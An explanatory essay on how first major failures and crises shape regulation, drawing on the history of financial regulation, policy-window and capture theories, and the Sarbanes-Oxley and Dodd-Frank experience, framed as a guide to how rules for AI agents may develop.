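# How first major failures change regulation, and what that predicts for AI agents

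## What is a first major incident, and what can regulators do after one?

Regulation of an industry often changes after a conspicuous failure, such as a crash, a spill or a scandal. Congress required double hulls on oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska in 1989. It required ethics review of federally funded medical research after the public learned in 1972 that researchers in Alabama had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. These rules sometimes last and do good. Sometimes they cost more than they save, or the industry gets them weakened once public attention has moved on, and both can happen to the same law.

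AI agents now face the same prospect. Their first serious failures became public in 2026, including an incident involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Finance is a natural comparison because it has a long record of crashes and of automated trading. Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and driverless cars also have records of their own. Comparing such different industries requires a few clearly defined terms.

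### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions, in software or in the world, with little human direction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent doing a financial analyst's work. It might query a database, fetch market data from an outside service, run a calculation and email the result. A language model, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's replies, decides during the work which steps to take, how many, and in what order.

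With older systems, a person or a fixed rule decides what to do with the output. A bank officer or a bank's fixed rule decides on a loan after a credit-scoring model returns a number, and a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer. An agent can act before anyone has read its output. Its steps are also hard to judge one at a time. For example, emailing a spreadsheet is routine unless the agent filled it from confidential records four steps earlier.

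According to work reviewed in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), no legal definition of AI agents had won general acceptance by the end of 2025. Singapore's framework for governing agents also notes the lack of an agreed definition, and refers only to "some degree of independent planning and action taking". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work on a complex task over a long period. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes agents as differing by degree in their autonomy, their efficacy (roughly, how much they can change their surroundings), the complexity of their goals and their generality. A legislator who wants to regulate agents has to set a threshold somewhere on those scales, and none of them has an obvious one.

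### First major incidents

A first major incident is the first failure of a technology or practice that is harmful and public enough to put its regulation on the political agenda. People also have to attribute the harm to a practice that a regulator could change.

The harm can be slight. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by a research group that studies the future of AI, rates the harm from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as too small to measure, yet the accident reinforced a tightening of nuclear safety rules that had already begun. The attribution can be wrong. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle on meat-and-bone meal, which has nothing to do with genetic engineering, but AI Impacts list it among the events that helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. (They also say that they checked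 some of their cases only lightly, and they credit the same shift in opinion to the cloning of Dolly the sheep.)

The first major incident is the first to reach the political agenda, which may not be the first to occur. The Tuskegee syphilis study in Alabama had been doing harm for decades before it reached that agenda in 1972. For most of that time it had no effect on the law because hardly anyone outside medicine knew of it. Even with this definition, dating the first major incident can take judgement. In 1964 it came out that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings, patients sued, and more research hospitals set up review committees, but a general statute came only in 1974, after Tuskegee and a scandal over the deliberate infection of mentally ill children with hepatitis. A historian could reasonably date the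 first major incident to 1964 or 1972, which would put the delay between incident and law at ten years or two. Any claim about how fast governments respond therefore depends partly on the starting date.

Political scientists use a broader term, focusing event, for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. A focusing event need not be the first of its kind or result from anyone's practice, and it does not guarantee a new law. Birkland found that outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, while the accident at Three Mile Island, which caused no visible damage, had less concrete results in an already polarised debate.

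That deadlock also illustrates the policy window, an idea the political scientist John Kingdon put forward in 1984. A policy window is the limited time when a rule can pass because attention to a problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe these as three separate streams of activity, which advocates of a particular solution try to join while they can. Oil-spill legislation had been before Congress for years when the tanker ran aground. If no proposal is ready, attention may well move to something else before anyone writes one.

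People who work on AI risk often speak of a "warning shot". AI Impacts notes that writers use the phrase inconsistently, and one definition it quotes requires a global catastrophe. The phrase more commonly means an AI failure that does limited harm but clearly shows that worse could follow. Such a failure becomes a first major incident only if it gets onto the political agenda.

### The instruments

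Governments and industries can respond with six kinds of instrument. The table ranks them by how much each changes what a whole industry has to do.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it changes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A national or state legislature | Legal duties for everyone the law covers | A year or two when a window opens; otherwise it can stall for a decade or more |
| Binding rule | An agency with power from a statute | Legal duties, within that statute's limits | Often about a year from proposal to final text, sometimes many years |
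| Supervisory guidance | An agency that inspects firms | What inspectors expect; no legal duty | As fast as the agency can agree on a text |
| Enforcement under old law | Agencies, prosecutors, sometimes private plaintiffs | The conduct of one firm, under a duty it already had | Can start at once; a contested case may take years |
| Industry self-regulation | An industry body, usually under an agency | Conditions of membership | Quick if the body exists, slow if firms must build it |
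| Voluntary pledge | Companies, often at a government's request | Public promises | Days or weeks |

The instruments are not ranked here by how much harm they can do. A fraud prosecution under an old statute can ruin a company, while guidance alone does not.

Statutes often set an aim and leave the details to agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that Congress delegates to agencies the power to write regulations with the force of law. A company may therefore wait years after an act passes before it knows exactly what the act requires.

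US agencies usually make binding rules under the Administrative Procedure Act. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a "major" rule, meaning one with a large economic effect. An agency can skip the proposal and comments if it finds "good cause", for example in an emergency. It then often issues an interim final rule and asks for comments afterwards. Agencies rarely skip the proposal for major rules. Of the 1,177 issued between January 2013 and January 2025, GAO found 128, or about 11 per cent, that met the criteria for its review of rules issued without one. Outside the two peak years of the COVID-19 pandemic, there were between two and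 ten a year. An AI incident that officials treated as an emergency could plausibly justify skipping these steps, but the agency would still need a statute giving it power over the matter.

Estimates of how long a rule normally takes vary. In 2009 GAO reviewed 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the median at 401 days and regards the very slow rules as outliers. Some of the gap arises because GAO's figure is an average, which a fourteen-year rule pulls up, while Cato's is a median. Cato also counts from the first published notice, which leaves out any earlier drafting. The longer count is probably closer to what a company experiences when it waits to learn its duties after an incident.

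Undoing a recent rule can be much quicker. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can reject a newly finished rule by joint resolution. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, counted 15 rules that Congress had repealed this way. Repeal took 48 days on average and 12 days at the fastest.

Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of what it expects. General statements of policy are exempt from the comment procedure, which is one reason agencies like them. The Federal Reserve Board (2021), which supervises many American banks, confirmed in a binding rule that guidance "does not have the force and effect of law" and that the agencies do not take enforcement action based on it. Banks still tend to read guidance closely because the agencies that issue it also inspect them.

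Regulators can enforce existing law without new legislation or rules. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever technology a company uses, as long as existing law covers the conduct. In industry self-regulation, a body that firms fund writes and enforces rules for its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American stockbrokers, overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A voluntary pledge is the least binding option because a company can usually withdraw it, but a company that advertises a pledge and then breaks it may have broken the law against deceiving customers.

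### Four outcomes

Some incidents produce no response. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Recalibrating risk* that American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have brought no significant regulatory change. The description of *Policy Shock*, the book that contains their chapter, also mentions responses that only mask inaction. Failures that changed nothing are easy to overlook because researchers tend to study the ones that changed something. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their own cases this way. They also point to reforms that did not follow a crisis, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990. A list of famous disasters and the laws that followed is therefore weak evidence that disasters reliably produce laws.

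A lasting improvement is a rule that keeps most of its strength for years and prevents more harm than it causes. The first condition is easier to check than the second. Ethics review of medical research has lasted for half a century, but to judge whether it is an improvement, we have to weigh the people it protected against the research it delayed.

Overshoot is a response that is later judged, on stated evidence, to do more harm than good or to address the wrong cause. European restrictions on genetically modified crops may have addressed the wrong cause, to the extent that they grew out of mad cow disease.

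The fourth outcome is capture or rollback. Rollback is the later weakening of a rule by repeal, exemption, delay or lax enforcement, and it can be observed. Regulatory capture, in which regulation is written or enforced to favour the regulated industry's interest over the public's, is one possible explanation for rollback. A government may also roll back a rule because the rule went too far, in which case the rollback is a correction.

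In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. They want anyone who alleges it to state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn, to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and to show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They concede that this demanding test may miss real cases. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or wholly replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but not eliminated them. They expect weak capture to be fairly common.

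The same law can show both overshoot and capture, even though one suggests too much regulation and the other too little. American limits on cotton dust in textile mills are a disputed example. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, presumably because the same expense would now keep newcomers out. If that is right, a costly rule survived partly because its cost suited the largest firms. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American politics or public support for the rule would explain its survival equally well. Nearly every regulation benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary is weak evidence of capture.

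Neither charge means much without a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can change the verdict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every payment that an AI agent makes. It costs companies $300 million a year and prevents $100 million a year of fraud, so it overshoots. Now add a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that costs $50 billion, and suppose that the rule halves that chance. The expected saving rises by $250 million a year, to $350 million, and the rule pays for itself. If the largest companies had lobbied for this rule over a cheaper one because they already employed the staff to approve payments and their rivals did not, the capture would be strong on the first set of figures and weak on the second. The 1 per cent is the hard figure to estimate, because very little data exists just after a first major incident.

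## Why do failures produce new rules, and why do the rules later weaken?

Legislators can attend to only a few of the problems that reach them, and most explanations of why failures lead to rules start from that limit. The best known is Kingdon's theory of the three streams and the policy window, which he based on 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in Washington.

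The problem stream holds the conditions that people think government should address, and an accident can add one overnight. The policy stream holds proposals that specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups draft and revise for years, often with no particular accident in mind. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A rule becomes likely when someone connects the three. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs because they put time and reputation into an idea and wait for a chance to promote it. After a disaster, the entrepreneur presents the existing proposal as the answer, and legislators who want to show that they are acting may adopt it before the window closes. The window closes when legislators feel they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt to act fails, or when another event takes over the news.

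The proposal therefore often predates the accident that leads to its adoption, so the law can fit that accident badly even if no one acted in bad faith.

Many disasters led to little change, and Birkland's work shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether specialists are ready to push for it. After each new earthquake, an established community of seismologists and engineers pressed for research and safer buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and the congressional hearings after them dealt mostly with relief for the victims.

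Kingdon's theory explains a law after the fact more easily than it predicts one. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American statutes, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, and finds that close elections, a huge bank merger and a pandemic led to legislation, as did financial crises. It concludes that nobody can reliably tell in advance which events will lead to a law.

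### Three centuries of crashes

Finance has an unusually long record for checking these ideas. Stuart Banner's 1997 article *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* covers about 300 years of English and American securities law and attributes new regulation mainly to crashes. Prices in England fell in 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s, and Parliament debated new rules during or soon after five of those six falls. New York passed the first significant American statute in 1792, after a crash that year, and the federal securities acts followed the crash of 1929. Banner found no burst of regulation that he could plausibly trace to the telegraph or the telephone, although traders adopted both almost as soon as they appeared.

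Banner's explanation differs a little from Kingdon's. Banner argues that hostility to speculators is always there. A critic complained in 1697 that share trading distracted merchants from their proper business, and Thomas Jefferson made much the same complaint in 1791. While prices rise, restrictions can't pass because too many people are making money. A crash turns some of them into critics, so it works mainly by removing opposition to rules that others already wanted. Banner calls this a general trend and not a law of nature, and none of the proposals he dates matches the fall in prices of 1758–62.

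Banner explains when governments adopt rules but not what happens to those rules once markets recover. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covers both. Dagher chose ten booms and busts, mostly from the economic historians Kindleberger and Aliber's standard list of great bubbles. He left out the Dutch tulip mania as too small, added the English crisis of 1825, and treated the American, Irish and Spanish booms of the 2000s as separate cases. For each, he used existing histories to judge whether governments loosened laws, supervision and enforcement during the boom and tightened them after the bust.

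In nearly every case Dagher studied, financial oversight weakened during the boom and tightened after the crash. Governments that praised free markets also subsidised credit, and the party in power usually lost office after the crash to one that promised stricter oversight. Sweden in the early 1990s fits this pattern least well. It had deregulated its banks, but supervision did not weaken during the boom, and the reaction afterwards was milder. Dagher also analysed World Bank surveys of bank regulation from 2001 to 2011 and found that countries tightened their rules more when a banking crisis had cost the government more.

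Dagher chose these ten cases because they all ended in spectacular busts. He has no sample of booms in which governments relaxed the rules and no crash followed, so his study cannot show how often relaxation leads to a crash. Regulation is also hard to measure. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was flat in real terms during the dot-com boom and grew steeply after the crash, as the theory predicts. But Irish spending on regulatory staff rose throughout the country's boom, even though the government openly favoured light-touch regulation.

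The Bubble Act of 1720, the most famous early case, banned new joint-stock companies that lacked official approval. According to Dagher, the South Sea Company, whose shares soared that year, pushed for the act to stop rivals from competing for investors' money, and Parliament passed it in June, before the company collapsed. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, instead describes it as the work of a Parliament infuriated by the collapse. Public anger after the crash better explains why the act stayed in force for a century than why Parliament passed it. Parliament repealed it in June 1825, during the next great boom and under pressure from private interests, and a banking panic followed within months. Banner's claim that all English securities regulation of the eighteenth century followed a fall in prices therefore needs at least one exception.

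### Romano on haste and inertia

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that crises produce bad rules. Nobody fully understands a financial crisis while it is happening, but legislators who want to be re-elected cannot wait until they do, because voters and the press reward action. Congress therefore takes ready-made proposals from policy entrepreneurs, some of whom designed them for quite different problems. It also leaves many of the details to agencies, which lets its members claim credit if the rules work and blame the agencies if they fail.

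The mistakes then last, because a bill to correct them has to get through committees, both chambers and the president like any other bill. Congress took eleven years to make fairly small revisions to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Meanwhile, the next crisis produces another layer of law. Romano calls this pattern the iron law of financial regulation.

*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) proposes sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The review before renewal would have a fixed timetable, a panel of experts appointed by the legislature, and a streamlined vote on whether to keep or change the law. Romano would also let agencies grant exemptions and try rules on a small scale first. She expects less lobbying over the first version of each rule, because companies would know they had a second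 chance to make their case, with better evidence.

If her argument is right, important laws should cluster after crises, demand more of companies than laws passed in calm times, rely on old proposals, and stay in force despite evidence against them. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested the first two predictions on 25 important American banking statutes passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted a statute as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. The ten crisis-driven statutes contained an average of 1,220 words that impose constraints, such as "shall" and "must", compared with 339 in the other fifteen. They also contained nearly three times as many conditional terms, such as "unless" and "except", which she used to measure complexity.

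By Romano's dates, crisis periods cover 21 of those 84 years. Most of the 25 important banking laws passed outside those periods, but Congress passed about twice as many per year during crises. This supports a weaker claim than her 2014 statement that such laws are "invariably crisis driven". In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022) ranked statutes by a citation-based measure of importance and found that the link to crises is strong for securities laws but much weaker for banking laws. Romano objects that their list is not suited to testing her thesis.

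The word counts are weak evidence about quality. With only ten crisis laws, one very long law, such as the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act that followed the 2008 crisis, can raise the average a lot. A longer law may also be a better one, and Romano accepts that more regulation after a crisis is not necessarily a mistake. Her account would have stronger support if Congress passed ready-made proposals mostly unchanged, but *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* finds that entrepreneurs in its seven cases rarely got their ideas through without substantial changes. Seven cases are also too few to settle the question. The prediction about old proposals is probably the weakest part of her account, and the prediction about haste the most plausible.

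### Coffee on why reform needs a crash

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees with Romano about the timing but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks the public would get very little financial reform without crises.

Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* builds on the economist Mancur Olson's argument about collective action. A large bank may gain or lose a fortune from one rule, so it pays for lobbyists. Millions of investors and depositors may have more at stake in total, but each has little reason to spend time or money on a benefit that everyone else will share. Small, well-organised groups therefore tend to beat large, scattered ones. Coffee argues that after a crisis, public anger encourages political entrepreneurs to bear the cost of organising people who would not organise themselves, and a reform passes.

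Then the anger fades and the industry regains its advantage. Agencies implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and the legislature starts to cut back the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall a "regulatory sine curve". He thinks rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, are especially likely to be weakened. Few voters follow them, and even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks because stricter rules can reduce lending and employment. Rules passed after a vivid fraud should last longer. Coffee remarks that nobody could have campaigned to repeal the regulation of mutual funds after Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

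Coffee's theory would be hard to defend if legislatures often passed strong rules in calm times against the wishes of an organised industry. Romano classes fifteen banking statutes as unrelated to crises, but some of them loosened regulation, so they do not show this pattern. The American acid rain programme of 1990 is a better counterexample, though it comes from outside finance. It followed no crisis, and power companies had fought controls for years.

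A second way to refute Coffee would be to find post-crisis rules that stay strong even though their beneficiaries are scattered and the industry wants them gone. But his theory is hard to refute this way because the curve doesn't specify how soon rules should weaken. By his own account, the American securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for about half a century, while the retreat from Dodd-Frank began within a few years. He offers reasons for the difference, such as more vivid villains after 1929, but he found them after he knew the outcome.

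Coffee's comparison with Europe is easier to test. A single party can control the American government, so lobbyists who win over that party's leaders can get a law changed. No party or leader has that much control over the European Union. Coffee therefore expects the EU to be slower both to adopt reforms and to weaken them, and in 2018 he saw no weakening there comparable to the American one.

### A ratchet or a curve?

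Romano expects rules to accumulate, while Coffee expects them to rise and fall. Romano tested both predictions by counting constraining words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015. The count rose for almost the whole century. Its largest dip came in the late 1990s, and within three years of the low point it had passed its earlier peak. She concludes that the record is inconsistent with the rise and fall Coffee predicts.

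She is right about the text of the rules, but much of the erosion that Coffee describes doesn't show up in a word count. An agency can stop enforcing a rule without removing it, and an exemption that frees half an industry may add words to the rulebook. Enforcement data give Coffee some support. Research on Canada that the University of Oxford (2018) published on its law blog found that securities enforcement rose after the 2008 crisis and later fell. The study used one regulator, Ontario's, to represent the country, and a fall in cases can also mean that fewer people are breaking the law. Still, it seems likely that both patterns are real, with rulebooks growing steadily while enforcement rises and falls.

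The choice between the two accounts matters most for the sunset proposal. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless Congress renews it, so inaction helps the law's opponents instead of its supporters. This is an improvement if Romano is right and inaction mostly preserves mistakes. If Coffee is right, it is dangerous, because the renewal vote would come when the public has stopped paying attention but the industry has not.

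Coffee replies to those who would discourage crisis legislation that flaws in reform laws are usually removed quickly in the second half of the cycle anyway. He and Romano disagree about how quickly this happened with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies and led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls. Romano complains that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms, while Coffee, who also counts changes by the audit regulator, writes that the requirement "was quickly cut back". He concedes that it had cost smaller companies too much, so both agree that Congress made an error and that it was later corrected.

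Sunset clauses have a precedent outside finance. In *Regulating After Crises*, Blackman (2011) praises those in the USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because they forced a second debate in a calmer atmosphere. Congress made most of the expiring powers permanent in 2006, which shows that a law can survive its sunset date. But the security agencies, an organised and influential group, supported renewal. The precedent is less reassuring for bank regulation because a group with similar organisation and influence would oppose renewing a banking law.

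Another approach is to prolong public attention. Taub (2014), in *Regulating in the Light*, proposes "sunlight hearings" after a crisis, to make use of political entrepreneurs' energy. A possible model is the Senate banking committee's hearings of 1932 to 1934, which, according to *The political economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), fuelled public indignation and shaped that period's securities laws. Hearings do not make a law expire, so they carry less risk if Coffee is right, but they also do less to remove a bad rule if Romano is right.

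### When does weakening count as capture?

Coffee's account resembles capture theory, but his banks want something different from the companies in the theory's classic version. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and support prices. In return, the industry provides votes and money. It can usually offer more than consumers can, for the same reason that Olson's small groups beat large ones. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

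In Stigler's account companies want regulation, and in Coffee's they want to escape it. Both can be true, because a rule that costs a company money may cost its rivals more. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of the bank Goldman Sachs, said in an interview that burdensome regulation sometimes "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". Romano quotes the remark to explain why big banks may not press for repeal. Carpenter and Moss's book uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where industry pressure removes protections. Capture can therefore explain a rule's survival and its repeal equally well, unless someone states in advance which kind to expect.

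Industries sometimes act with allies. The financial historians Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber argue that American banking law came from lasting bargains, first between small banks and farmers' movements and later between very large banks and city activists. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* disputes that such alliances last. It finds that most form for a single bill and sometimes fall apart before it passes.

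Carpenter and Moss's test requires a stated public interest, a shift away from it, and an industry that meant to cause the shift and could have done so. The test is hard to pass even in a case that looks obvious. The South Sea Company wanted the Bubble Act and had bribed members of Parliament, so its intent and means are clear. But the public interest is unclear, because many of the companies that the act suppressed were frauds, and a disinterested Parliament might have acted against them too. The company's influence also can't explain the century of enforcement that followed its disgrace.

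Evidence of influence also does not prove that the public lost. Dagher notes research suggesting that small banks shaped post-Depression American banking law to suit themselves. But he adds that the country then had no financial crisis until the mid-1980s, which might suggest that the rules also served the wider economy. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture at most.

Rules can also weaken without any lobbying. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short* lists fading memories of a crisis and industry influence as separate explanations. In Dagher's simple version, voters and honest politicians come to believe during a long boom that a crash is unlikely, so they see less reason to protect against one. In the formal model of *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), elections make the swings in regulation larger, and competent politicians take risks with regulation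 to signal their ability to voters. Dagher also suggests that the boom itself may produce close ties between bankers and politicians, because politicians find bankers useful allies in good times and an embarrassment after a crash.

Some scholars took the slow writing of rules under Dodd-Frank as a sign of regulatory capture. Romano replies that the number and complexity of the rules, some of which needed several agencies to agree, would explain the delay equally well.

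These explanations imply different patterns. If lobbying is the main cause, the provisions that cost the industry most and that the public understands least should weaken first, even in bad times. If optimism is the cause, rules of all kinds should loosen as the boom goes on, including those that no organised group opposes. If a government is correcting a rule that went too far, it should be able to point to evidence about the rule's costs and benefits, and it should keep the parts that the evidence supports.

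## What happened to the laws passed after financial crises?

The U.S. Congress passed laws after the 1929 crash that are still in force, but it passed none in response to the near-collapse of a hedge fund in 1998. It passed large reforms after the accounting scandals of 2001–02 and the 2008 financial crisis, and has since cut back parts of both.

### The crash of 1929

American share prices fell by almost 90 per cent between September 1929 and the summer of 1932. The Securities Act of 1933 then required companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to register them and disclose their finances. It also let investors sue over false statements. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies traded on stock exchanges to report regularly, and created the SEC to enforce both laws.

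Coffee dates the first serious loosening to the 1980s, when the SEC made it easier for companies to sell securities privately and let large issuers register securities in advance. He describes many of the removed provisions as arguably outdated, so the changes look more like updating the rules than regulatory capture.

Some evidence also suggests that the disclosure rules did good. In 1964 Congress extended the 1934 Act's requirements to larger companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that, between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained more than 10 per cent relative to companies the rules already covered. Investors apparently expected disclosure to be worth more than it cost, although other things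 can move share prices over such a long period.

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred commercial banks from underwriting securities, partly because Congress believed that banks had sold the public bad bonds in the 1920s. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, compared bonds from that decade and found that those underwritten by commercial banks' affiliates had defaulted less often than similar ones from independent investment banks. On this evidence, the ban probably went too far, at least for its main stated aim. It also protected investment banks from competition. The Federal Reserve loosened the ban during the 1980s, and Congress repealed the act's main provisions in 1999. Those provisions had lasted 66 years despite the weak evidence for them, so a law's survival is poor evidence that it works.

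### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the wealthy. Two of its partners won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. It began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of its investors' and partners' money and more than $120 billion of assets, most of which it had bought with borrowed money. It also held derivatives with a face value of over $1 trillion. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

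LTCM bet largely that unusual gaps between the prices of similar securities would narrow. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, investors rushed to the safest assets, the gaps widened, and LTCM lost most of its capital within weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden sale of the fund's positions would spread the losses, so it brought LTCM's main creditors together. On 23 September, 14 banks and brokers agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund.

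Taxpayers paid nothing and no ordinary saver lost a deposit, so few voters had reason to be angry. American share prices were back at record highs by the end of November. This fits Banner's account of earlier centuries, in which restrictions fail while investors are making money.

The policy window had both a problem and a proposal. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had asked publicly whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. The heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC, the most influential officials in the field, objected. In October, weeks after the rescue, Congress barred Born's agency from acting on the idea for about six months.

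Those officials did respond, but with weaker measures. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of the main financial regulators, published its report on LTCM in April 1999. The group blamed excessive borrowing and recommended that large hedge funds disclose more, but it did not propose regulating them directly. A bill to require the disclosure never became law. Bank supervisors issued guidance on lending to hedge funds. In 2000, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation.

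Critics regard this as the most damaging omission of the period. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, called the 2000 law a key turning point on the way to that crisis. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue in 2008 largely because of derivatives it had sold. However, four of the commission's ten members dissented from its report. Hedge funds also played a fairly small part in the 2008 crisis, so a 1999 statute aimed only at them might have prevented another failure like LTCM's without preventing that crisis.

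The case for capture is also incomplete. Derivatives dealers lobbied against regulation and got what they wanted. But Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, had long argued on principle that such markets are self-regulating, and a sincere mistake would have led to the same result. The idea of supervising hedge funds, which a near-disaster had helped introduce, came back anyway. The SEC required their managers to register in 2004, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2006. A real disaster then led Congress to put a registration requirement into the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, twelve years after the near-disaster.

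### Enron and the cost of section 404

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. Congress was still arguing over its response when the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the final version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to none, and President Bush signed it five weeks after WorldCom's admission.

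The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. Its most disputed part, section 404, requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the checks that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. The company's auditor must then "attest to, and report on" that assessment. Coffee points out that this wording did not require a full audit of the controls. The board added that requirement in 2004, in its Auditing Standard No. 2. Much of the cost that critics blame on a panicked Congress therefore came from the board, which had nearly two years to consider the requirement.

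The SEC estimated in 2003 that section 404 would cost each company about $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. That figure included auditors' fees, and the companies were large, with average sales of around $5 billion. The two numbers are therefore not directly comparable, but the official estimate was still far too low.

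The burden fell hardest on small companies because much of the work costs about the same whatever a company's size. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the size at which the requirement first applied. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests the controls did some good. But compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

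In 2007 the oversight board replaced its standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, which directed auditors to focus on the controls most likely to miss a serious error and to fit the audit to the company's size. An SEC study in 2009 found that the average annual compliance cost for companies subject to the auditor's check had fallen about 19 per cent, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of that drop may have come from practice rather than from the new standard.

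Congress and the SEC then exempted more companies:

- In 2010 Congress permanently excused companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's check. The SEC had been postponing it for them since the start.
- In 2012 the JOBS Act excused most newly listed companies for up to five years.
- In 2020 the SEC excused many companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

These exemptions have weaker support than the change of 2007. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) studied small exempt companies from 2007 to 2014 and estimated that the exemption saved them $388 million in audit fees. It also estimated that they lost $719 million in earnings because some failed to find and fix weak controls, and that the exemption delayed a $935 million fall in share values that prompt disclosure would have caused. The $935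 million is partly a transfer, since anyone who sold before the bad news gained what the buyer lost. The lost earnings alone exceed the savings in audit fees, although companies also saved staff time, which those fees don't include.

The original audit standard was too burdensome for small companies. The 2007 revision corrected this by reducing the rule's cost while keeping the rule itself. The later exemptions may have gone too far, but there is little evidence that they resulted from regulatory capture. Small companies lobbied for relief, but they had evidence that the rule was hurting them.

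### Dodd-Frank and the agencies

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 left far more to agencies than Sarbanes-Oxley had. By July 2014, according to Romano, all 280 of its deadlines for specific rules had passed and agencies had missed 45 per cent of them. Agencies had finished 52 per cent of the 398 rules the act required and had not yet proposed 24 per cent. Romano blames intensive lobbying for part of the delay. She adds that a rule nobody can finish in several years was probably a bad idea.

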